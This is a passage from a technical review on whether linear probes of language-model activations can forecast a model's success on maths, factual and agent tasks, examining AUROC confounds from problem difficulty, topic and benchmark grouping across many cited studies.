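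Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A prompt probe gives both attempts in such a pair the same score, and a tie counts as half, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is true even of a perfect probe, which can rank problems but not attempts at the same problem.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a real case that matches the first example above. An agent attempted two bug-fixing tasks from the software project Django ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose every run gets its task's observed success rate as a score. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs, of which 18 lie within a single task and are ties. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, so the between-task AUROC is 0.988 and the pooled AUROC is

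0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90

The score has an AUROC of 0.90, but it contains no information about which of the ten runs at either task will fail.

λ is 0.18 with two tasks and shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. In two of the team's datasets, which have 500 and 6,306 tasks, more than 99.93% of pairs compare different tasks. When a test has one attempt per problem, as in the greedy results on MATH, λ is zero and the AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

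That ranking is what a router needs to decide which model should get which problem, but stopping a bad run early requires a within-problem signal. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how strong that signal would have to be by replaying recorded agent runs under fixed budgets of 5 and 10 million tokens. Stopping runs increased the number of tasks solved only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

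### A few tokens into the answer

Some researchers have argued that once a model has begun to write, its activations already show whether the attempt will succeed. They report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes applied to the reasoning, sometimes to its first four tokens. Bulut tested how much of this performance could come from problem difficulty alone.

The first test used 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut scored each answer by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other answer, so the score was whether that answer was right. This crude score uses neither the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, well inside the range reported for probes. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, scoring by one other attempt would give an AUROC of 0.82, below the ceiling of 0.90, so the ceiling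 for the DeepSeek-R1 answers is probably well above 0.873.

Bulut then rebuilt a probe that Joey David had published in 2025. David's probe read the first four tokens of the reasoning, and he reported an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut ran the recorded answers to the 128 MATH problems back through the DeepSeek model to recover the activations, then trained a similar probe. Its AUROC was 0.849 when it ranked answers across all the problems, but fell to 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) when it ranked only answers to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures.

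The table shows what happened when the probe read later tokens.

| Tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The probe's pooled score collapsed within the first 16 tokens of the response. It should have improved as the model wrote more if the probe had been detecting how the attempt was going. Bulut's explanation is that the first few tokens carry information from the prompt, including its difficulty, and that this information fades as the response continues. The model can still attend back to the question, so it may still have access to information that a probe can't find at the newest tokens. The result suggests that difficulty is easier to read at the end of the prompt than slightly later, although Bulut did not test a probe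 at the end of the prompt.

The within-problem result has exceptions. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three of the probes had a strong signal after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. Their three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of these problems, wrong answers were typically a quarter to a sixth as long as right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning, and the probe could detect this from the first tokens. Another probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average activations, was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Early tokens therefore contain some information about individual attempts, but on average it is weak.

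*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run their layers several times for each token. Adding activations from the first 48 tokens of an answer to a classifier that already had the activations at the last prompt token improved the AUROC by 0.049, so the early tokens held information that the prompt activations didn't supply. Much of this information may be how early the result appears in the answer. In 237 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the result appeared later in the right answer 78% of the time. A TF-IDF classifier given only the words of those 48 tokens picked the right answer in 76% of pairs, compared with 71% for the probe.

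Bulut's evidence has other limits. All the problems were mathematical, and the activations came from a compressed, 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, whose most likely next token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. In a preregistered test, Bulut added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens to the question-based classifier for Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 17 test problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test couldn't rule out a moderate benefit.

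Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found much the same with agents, which makes Bulut's result more convincing. They probed two open models after one to ten turns on software tasks, and the average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Failures sometimes became easier to spot later in a run. For agents built on Llama-3 models, a classifier based on the agent's visible behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. But for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the classifier stayed at chance throughout.

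### What has the model worked out by the end of the prompt?

A prompt probe is also limited by how much of the problem the model has worked through before it writes anything. At that point, the model's activations might encode a plan, or even the answer, or little more than the type of problem.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found evidence of planning in small models they trained from scratch on artificial maths problems. Each problem described how a set of quantities depended on one another, in sentences such as "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", and asked for one of them. Many quantities were irrelevant to the question. The training solutions computed only the necessary ones, and the models learned to do the same almost without exception. A model has to identify which quantities matter before it starts if it is to leave out the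 irrelevant ones from the first step onwards.

To check this, the team cut the text off at the end of the question, appended the name of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict from the last layer whether the solution would need that quantity. They kept the language model frozen, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer that let it handle the appended name. The probe's accuracy was above 99% on problems of the lengths used in training and about 95% on the longest ones, which needed up to 32 operations. It did much worse on a randomly initialized model, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

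Some of the models' mistakes were also predictable. When the team changed which quantity a problem asked for, the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need, even in solutions that were otherwise correct. For between half and five-sixths of these quantities, the probe had already marked the quantity as necessary before the solution began. For wrong solutions, the team probed the activations just before the first faulty step, which was often well into the solution. The study therefore offers less support for forecasting wrong answers from the prompt than for forecasting unnecessary steps.

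These models were also trained on only one family of problems, with all arithmetic done modulo 23, and the team were careful not to claim that the findings apply directly to large general-purpose models. Later work on such models suggests that when a problem takes several steps, they have usually computed little by the end of the prompt.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained linear probes to predict the values of A and B from the activations at every token and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B started its reasoning, the best probe identified B 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. During the reasoning, both figures rose to 100%. For five of the nine models, accuracy on A before the reasoning was 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were just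 predicting the most common digit.

A probe's failure to find a value is weak evidence that the value is absent from the activations. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) demonstrates this with maths questions, using ten copies of each that differ in a single digit. Any difference between the copies' activations at the last prompt token must come from that digit. By comparing the copies, a probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three models and over 90% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached at most 52%, even after training on about 45,000 questions.

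A probe's success can also be misleading. Merin found that an irrelevant number or the name of a colour could also be detected at the last token, so a probe that seems to detect a computed sum may instead be detecting the numbers being added.

To avoid both problems, Merin tested whether the model used an early result. Merin had the model answer problems like those of Kudo and colleagues without written reasoning, and replaced its activations at the last five tokens before the answer with those from another problem. If those tokens had carried an intermediate result, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's result. This happened in at most 0.3% of cases, while replacing the activations at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90%. This fits Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, although Merin could not rule out that the final answer starts to form slightly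 early. The test was inconclusive for problems with written reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports the same point with a simpler experiment on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were stopped before the first reasoning step and asked for the final answer. Only 1.5% of the answers were right. Yet prompt probes forecast success on GSM8K for closely related models with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.78. These forecasts can hardly depend on a finished answer, because the model doesn't have one yet. The probes more likely detect how difficult the problem is, or what type it is.

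The picture is different for questions that need little reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a difference-of-means probe to predict which of two answers a model would give, reading the activations just before the reasoning. For judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, the AUROC was at least 0.993 in all five models they tested. For logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88, and this was also the task on which reasoning helped most: it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. (These probes predicted the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.)

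Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a similar divide across 12 tasks. One task asked whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks counted the occurrences in writing. Probes predicted its answer no better than chance until it had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose from 51% to 97%. On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer much earlier, but their accuracy was lower than the model's own when it was asked to answer immediately. Xu and colleagues conclude that models form a rough impression early on, without a detailed plan.

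Models can still plan over short distances. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model normally ended its line with "rabbit", but suppressing the activations associated with that word made it write a different line ending in "habit". The model had apparently chosen the rhyme in advance. But a line of verse is far shorter than the reasoning a hard maths problem requires.

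### Groups with different success rates

The Django score gains from recognizing the task in the same way that a probe can gain from recognizing a topic or a benchmark. The size of this gain depends on how far apart the groups' success rates are. For two groups of equal size with success rates a and b, where a is the larger, a score that identifies only the group has an AUROC of

0.5 + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b))

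Suppose a model follows one type of instruction 95% of the time and another 60% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the two types scores 0.75, even if it can't predict which instructions within each type the model will follow. The same problem can arise when the data mixes software projects or models.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested classifiers on LiveClawBench, an agent benchmark whose creators sort its tasks into three difficulty levels, on which agents fail 31%, 71% and 96% of the time. A classifier that used only the difficulty level and the subject area reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Classifiers that observed the agent at work reached at most 0.752, and within a single task they were close to chance.

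Activations make this shortcut easy to take. In the two models the team probed during agent runs, probes identified the software project from activations with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Calculating the AUROC separately within each group removes the advantage of this shortcut. Unlike a comparison within one problem, this still allows a prompt probe to score above 0.5, because each group contains many problems to rank.

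## Are reasoning problems harder to forecast than factual questions?

Probes trained on maths problems suggest that reasoning problems are at most slightly harder to forecast than factual questions. A larger gap would be plausible, because a model can often retrieve a stored fact while processing the question but works through most of a multi-step problem after it starts to answer. The main evidence for a gap comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose trivia-trained probe forecast success on several kinds of factual question but did little better than guessing on school maths. This shows that a probe for facts does not transfer to reasoning, but not that prompt activations contain less information about success at reasoning.

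### A probe trained on trivia

The team tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and applied it to five other datasets. Three test factual recall: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a particular Olympic event. The fourth is one-step arithmetic, such as "What is 531 times 955?", and the fifth is GSM8K. None of the questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses are rare. The table gives the AUROC of the trivia direction on each dataset.

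| Model | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
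| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The low GSM8K scores varied by only about 0.02 between repetitions, so chance doesn't explain them. Training on more trivia questions wouldn't have helped, since the scores levelled off as the team added training questions.

The choice of layer explains part of the failure. The team picked each model's layer for its performance on trivia, which for Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. Using layer 32 instead raises that model's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.499 to 0.625. But even choosing layers in hindsight to suit GSM8K gives AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.68 across the six models.

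The same direction scores 0.78 to 0.86 on arithmetic, so numbers themselves are not the obstacle. But multiplying three-digit numbers is much harder for a language model than adding them, so a probe could do well just by telling the operations apart. If a model got every addition and subtraction right but only 40% of multiplications, and each operation made up a third of the questions, a score that identified only multiplication would have an AUROC of 0.92. A text baseline trained on arithmetic would have tested this, but the team did not train one.

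The direction may measure how familiar the subject of a question is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and those questions were concentrated at the low end of the scale, below the questions that the models tried and got wrong. If the direction does measure familiarity, it's unsurprising that it fails on GSM8K, because a typical problem there, such as how many clips Natalia sold in April and May, doesn't require remembering any facts about the person in it.

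### Maths without working

The GSM8K test also differed from the usual one in that its prompt contained three example problems, each answered with only a boxed number, and the models appear to have copied that format. They solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 36%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69% when Lugoloobi and colleagues let it write out its steps. The DeepSeek model received the same prompt, although it was trained to reason at length.

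The probe was therefore almost certainly predicting whether a model could answer a multi-step problem immediately. A model may fail different problems when it writes out its working first, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning in the usual sense.

### Probes trained on the maths itself

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a direction on each of the other datasets. The table gives the range, over the six models, of the accuracy they report for these directions in classifying questions as successes or failures.

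| Test questions | Direction trained on trivia | Direction trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 67–75% | 67–75% |
| Birth years | 51–64% | 65–79% |
| Cities | 50–80% | 71–81% |
| Medals | 51–61% | 64–78% |
| Arithmetic | 52–85% | 83–96% |
| GSM8K | 50% | 65–67% |

These seem to be balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. With plain accuracy, always predicting failure would score 89% for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, not 50%.

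Training the predictor on GSM8K removes most of the gap. Its accuracy on GSM8K is then about 4 points lower than on trivia on average, and the same for Ministral 8B. For three of the six models, it is higher than on Olympic medals, a purely factual task. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.7, so the activations contain information about whether the model will solve a GSM8K problem, even when it has to answer immediately.

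The middle column also shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still have a badly placed cut-off between success and failure. Ministral 8B's trivia direction ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy on them was 50% because the cut-off did not transfer. Anyone who applies a probe to a new kind of question would need some labelled examples to reset the cut-off.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six models above, allows a closer comparison. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for it on GSM8K and let the model write out its solutions. The probe's AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.758 for the trivia direction on trivia and 0.601 for the trivia direction on GSM8K. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information about whether the model will solve a maths problem. It doesn't prove that maths is as easy to forecast as trivia,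 because logistic regression has an advantage over the difference of means used for the trivia direction.

Probes often fail to transfer between other kinds of task too. The directions learned on the small factual datasets were mostly nearly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that each captured cues specific to its own dataset. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes reading the activations during the written reasoning also transferred poorly from maths to science. Probes trained on MATH scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself.

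### Text baselines on facts and on maths

On trivia, activations did not forecast a model's success better than the question text alone, though they should have if the forecasts drew on the model's memory. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the activation direction with two classifiers trained on embeddings of the questions. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 and beat the direction for five of the six models. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, reached 0.83 to 0.90 and beat it for all six.

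The embedding classifiers did much worse on questions unlike their training data. On the three other factual sets, the direction beat logistic regression in 17 of 18 comparisons. On the cities set, the direction scored 0.73 to 0.88 and logistic regression 0.66 to 0.71. The decision trees did worse than logistic regression in all 18 cases. The team thinks the classifiers overfit to TriviaQA, learning patterns such as which topics a model is bad at, which did not help on other datasets. The trivia-trained logistic regression scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on GSM8K, where the direction also failed.

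A third baseline was each model's stated confidence, as a percentage, that it could answer the question. Most of the AUROCs for this baseline were between 0.5 and 0.7. By far the highest was 0.913, for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where the direction's AUROC was 0.835.

On GSM8K's school maths problems, by contrast, the activation probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues clearly beat word-based and length baselines trained on the same problems. An embedding classifier might have done better than those baselines, but nobody in these studies trained one on GSM8K.

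### An early transfer test

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They added an extra output to a language model with 52 billion parameters and trained it to give the probability that the model would answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers per question to create the training labels. The training also changed the language model itself, which training a probe does not do, so the results may be better than a probe could achieve using the unchanged model's activations.

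One version of the predictor was trained on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC on each task.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
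| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

The trivia version did well on arithmetic and badly on GSM8K, just as the directions did three years later. The example solutions in the trivia version's GSM8K prompt included reasoning, so missing working can't fully explain the poor transfer. But its worst score was on LAMBADA, which requires no mathematics and little step-by-step reasoning, and where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. The hard cases may simply have in common that they don't look like quiz questions.

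The predictor's score on GSM8K rose by 0.128 after training on three more tasks, none of which consisted of word problems. A predictor trained on varied questions seems to learn something more general about success than one trained on trivia.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included helpful information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. On GSM8K, P(IK) generally rose as hints showed more of a correct solution, and it rose less when the hints came from incorrect solutions. P(IK) therefore depended on more than how obscure the subject was or how difficult the problem looked.

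### A matched comparison

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far, as it used the same models and the same kind of probe for both types of question. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA, and the maths problems came from MATH and GSM1K, which has about 1,000 word problems in the style of GSM8K. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens on the maths problems, enough for a worked solution. The probes were logistic regressions trained on activations at the last token of the question. All the labels came from greedy decoding, so random sampling did not limit the achievable AUROC for either type.

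The team plot the AUROCs without listing them, but approximate values can be calculated from their tables. On TriviaQA, for example, the probe on Gemma-2-9B's own activations beat the best probe on another model's activations by 0.031, which is 12.5% of the gap between the other probe's score and 1. That gap was therefore 0.031 / 0.125 = 0.248, so the other probe scored 0.752 and Gemma's own scored 0.783. The same calculation gives the following scores at the best layer, to within about 0.03.

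| Model | TriviaQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Success on MATH is at least as easy to forecast as success on trivia, and success on GSM1K is slightly harder to forecast than either. The difference between the two maths sets is larger than any consistent difference between maths and factual questions.

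Vocabulary probably explains much of this, just as it probably explains why TF-IDF did better on MATH than on GSM8K. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with "This text discusses" and a list of the question's names and nouns, then trained new probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' improvement over guessing on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, and about half on Mintaka. On GSM1K they scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

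A larger model, Qwen3-32B, fits the pattern less well. Its probe scored about 0.74 on MATH and only 0.58 on GSM1K, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on Mintaka and HotpotQA. The model may fail so few GSM1K problems that a probe has little to learn from, but success may also be harder to predict in stronger models.

Even this comparison isn't perfectly matched. The models had only 32 tokens for each factual answer, so the type of question and the room for reasoning changed together. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem by running its knowledge and reasoning benchmarks under both of its prompt templates, but its probes predict which option is correct rather than whether the model will choose it. None of these studies forecasts success on both facts and maths, each with and without written reasoning.

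### Whose activations are needed?

Factual questions and maths problems differ in how much a model's own activations help predict its success. Ashuach and colleagues compared probes that read the model's own activations with probes that read another model's activations for the same question. Over the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage on either type of question. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so a probe that read one model could predict another's success well just by predicting the success of the model it read.

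The team then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual sets, the model's own activations now did better than the other model's by 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layer for the three smaller models. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. On MATH, the difference was between −0.007 and +0.011. On GSM1K, the other model's activations did better by 0.09 or more, although these comparisons used only 142 to 216 problems.

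Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence of the factual result with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, the first model's P(IK) averaged 0.463 for those it got right and 0.408 for those the other got right. The second model's averages were 0.477 for those it got right and 0.409 for those the first got right.

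This makes sense if two models of similar ability find the same maths problems hard but have memorized different facts. But the effect is small. On the TriviaQA questions where the models disagreed, even the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59. Testing only on these questions also exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own activations, because any information in the other model's activations about what that model remembers leads to the wrong prediction when the two disagree. The test is good evidence that activations contain some information about what a particular model remembers, but this information adds little to forecasts on ordinary questions.

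## Do the activations encode difficulty, and whose difficulty is it?

Prompt activations contain information about how hard a problem is for people and, less clearly, about how hard it is for the model. On one collection of competition problems, probes predicted human difficulty with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. Much of the information about human difficulty is also in the problem's wording, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence about the model than it seems.

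### Measuring difficulty for people

The human ratings come from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each student has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty b, and the chance that the student solves the problem is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Suppose Ana has an ability of 2 and Ben has an ability of 0. On a problem of difficulty 1, Ana's chance of success is 73% and Ben's is 27%. On a problem of difficulty 3, their chances fall to 27% and 5%. In practice, statisticians know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so they choose the values that best fit the recorded results.

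This method can compare problems that different students attempted. If 27% of students like Ben solve one problem and 27% of students like Ana solve another, the first problem has a difficulty of 1 and the second has a difficulty of 3.

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used IRT to rate 3,975 problems from American competitions. Their collection, E2H-AMC, is the "AMC" dataset of the earlier sections. Besides the AMC contests, it includes AIME and the harder Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The organizers publish the percentage of entrants who solved each problem, and the team fitted the model to those percentages, assuming that entrants at a given level are equally able every year. They also added a guessing term c for multiple-choice problems:

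P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

With five options, c is about 0.2, which raises Ben's chance on the problem of difficulty 1 from 27% to 42%.

Finally, the team rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A problem about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.134, and one about the number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table has a difficulty of 0.784.

### Sixty models

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes to predict these ratings. They used 500 problems from each of three Easy2Hard-Bench datasets and 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the models.

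| Problems | Source of the difficulty ratings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | students | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | human contestants | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | language models | 0.37 | 0.58 |

These scores are for each model's best layer and token position. They are probably slightly too high, because the same cross-validation was used to choose the layer and position and to compute the scores.

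Model size makes little difference on AMC. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between each correlation and 1, and found that a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the gap by about 10% on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and 5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, one of the smallest models, reaches a correlation of 0.84 on AMC, and the best model, with 70 billion parameters, reaches 0.88. A model apparently doesn't need to be good at solving competition problems for its activations to show which ones are hard for people.

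Lugoloobi and Russell conclude from the gap between AMC and GSM8K that models encode human difficulty much better than difficulty for language models, but the two datasets differ in more than the source of their ratings. GSM8K contains only school-level word problems, and its ratings seem less certain. The two GSM8K examples that Ding and colleagues print have margins of ±0.111 and ±0.295, compared with ±0.018 to ±0.085 for their four AMC examples.

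The GSM8K ratings, too, partly reflect human judgements of difficulty. They come from the results of models on a public leaderboard, but Ding and colleagues selected the subset of models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgements. The ratings also measure how hard the problems were for that group of models, and different problems may be hard for the probed model.

### Both kinds of difficulty on the same problems

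Lugoloobi and colleagues removed most of these confounds by training probes for human difficulty and for the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: TF-IDF | Success rate: probe | Success rate: TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
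| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to predict in every row. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues forecast which AMC problems GPT-OSS-20B would fail under majority voting, a probe trained on the model's own results did better than the actual human ratings at all three effort settings.

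These results are compatible because they answer different questions. The correlation of 0.85 measures how well a probe recovers the human rating, and even a perfect copy of that rating can forecast the model's failures only as well as the rating itself does. Take six problems, with 6 as the hardest or riskiest:

| Problem | Human difficulty | Failure risk according to a success probe | Model's result |
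|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | solved |
| B | 2 | 2 | solved |
| C | 3 | 4 | failed |
| D | 4 | 3 | solved |
| E | 5 | 5 | solved |
| F | 6 | 6 | failed |

Suppose another probe reproduces the human ranking exactly, so its correlation with that ranking is 1. When used to predict failure, it correctly orders six of the eight pairs of failed and solved problems, an AUROC of 0.75. The success probe's correlation with the model's results is only 0.62, but it correctly orders seven pairs, an AUROC of 0.875.

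Success rates are also a noisier target than ratings based on many students, especially for GPT-OSS-20B with its five samples per problem. A strong model solves many problems every time, and these ties limit the correlation too. If a model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest, a probe that gives every problem a different score can reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.69, even if it ranks every failure below every success. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.64 therefore comes from the labels rather than from what the activations contain.

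Other comparisons also find that human and model difficulty overlap only partly. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) fitted IRT to the results of 32 language models. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.55 with human ratings of Codeforces problems and at 0.42 with the difficulty levels in MATH. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between models' average accuracy on a set of maths problems and the problems' ratings on a scale of how hard competition problems are for people.

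### Is the difficulty already in the text?

TF-IDF reaches 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty from the words alone. That is most of the probe's score. The probe's lead over TF-IDF is 0.09 to 0.15 for human difficulty and 0.15 to 0.19 for the model's success rate, so activations add more to the forecast that has the lower correlation. (Equal differences in correlation aren't strictly comparable at different heights, so this is only a rough guide.)

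A score could correlate with difficulty just by identifying which competition a problem came from, because the competitions differ in topic and style as well as difficulty. Suppose half of the problems came from one competition and half from another, and every problem in the second was harder than every problem in the first. A score that identified only the competition would then have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with difficulty. The real competitions overlap in difficulty, so the correlation would be lower. Lugoloobi and colleagues report only the pooled correlation, not the correlation within each competition.

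Simpler features of the text explain little of the difficulty. Prompt length has a correlation of 0.15 with human difficulty on AMC. Gjølbye and colleagues found that five descriptors together, including the number of words, sentences and numerals, explained about 4% of the variation in model difficulty for code and 8% for maths.

Topic seems to matter much more. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations of the last prompt token, using DeepMath, a collection of mostly hard maths problems rated from about 3 to 9. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree after removing what other variables explain, in this case the topic, the prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its next token.

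| Model | Correlation with rated difficulty | After removing the other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |

For the Qwen model, almost nothing is left. The test can't show which variable is responsible, and removing uncertainty may also remove some real information about difficulty. But it shows that a correlation of 0.85 can come largely from information available without sophisticated judgement of the problem.

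The same probes did detect some differences in difficulty within topics. When Lee and colleagues applied them to 500 MATH problems without retraining, the correlation with the five difficulty levels was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.25 for DeepSeek and 0.41 for Llama. The correlations within subjects, averaged across the seven subjects, were about the same (0.49, 0.22 and 0.43), so recognizing a problem's subject doesn't explain these results.

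*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026), a replication, also rules out a dependence on English wording. The researchers had GPT-5.1 translate the AMC problems into 20 languages and probed three Llama models and Qwen3-8B. Probes trained and tested in the same language had average correlations of 0.80 to 0.85. Probes tested in a different language reached 0.76 to 0.78 at a suitable layer.

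For Llama-3.1-8B, probes tested in the language they were trained on worked best around layer 30 of 32, while probes transferred best between languages around layer 16. Using the late layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.18, but using the middle layer within one language lowered it by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues suggest that models first form an estimate of difficulty that is shared across languages and then make it specific to the language.

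Their result is strong evidence that the probe does not rely on particular English words as a shortcut. But a good translation preserves the topic, numbers and formulas, so a probe could still recognize a hard type of problem in any language. The team also chose the layer and the penalty using the test problems, which would inflate the scores slightly.

Together, these tests suggest that the human-difficulty probe mostly relies on features of the question, such as its topic and the kind of mathematics it needs. The model may represent these features much better than TF-IDF does and still not estimate difficulty separately.

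### Difficulty and uncertainty

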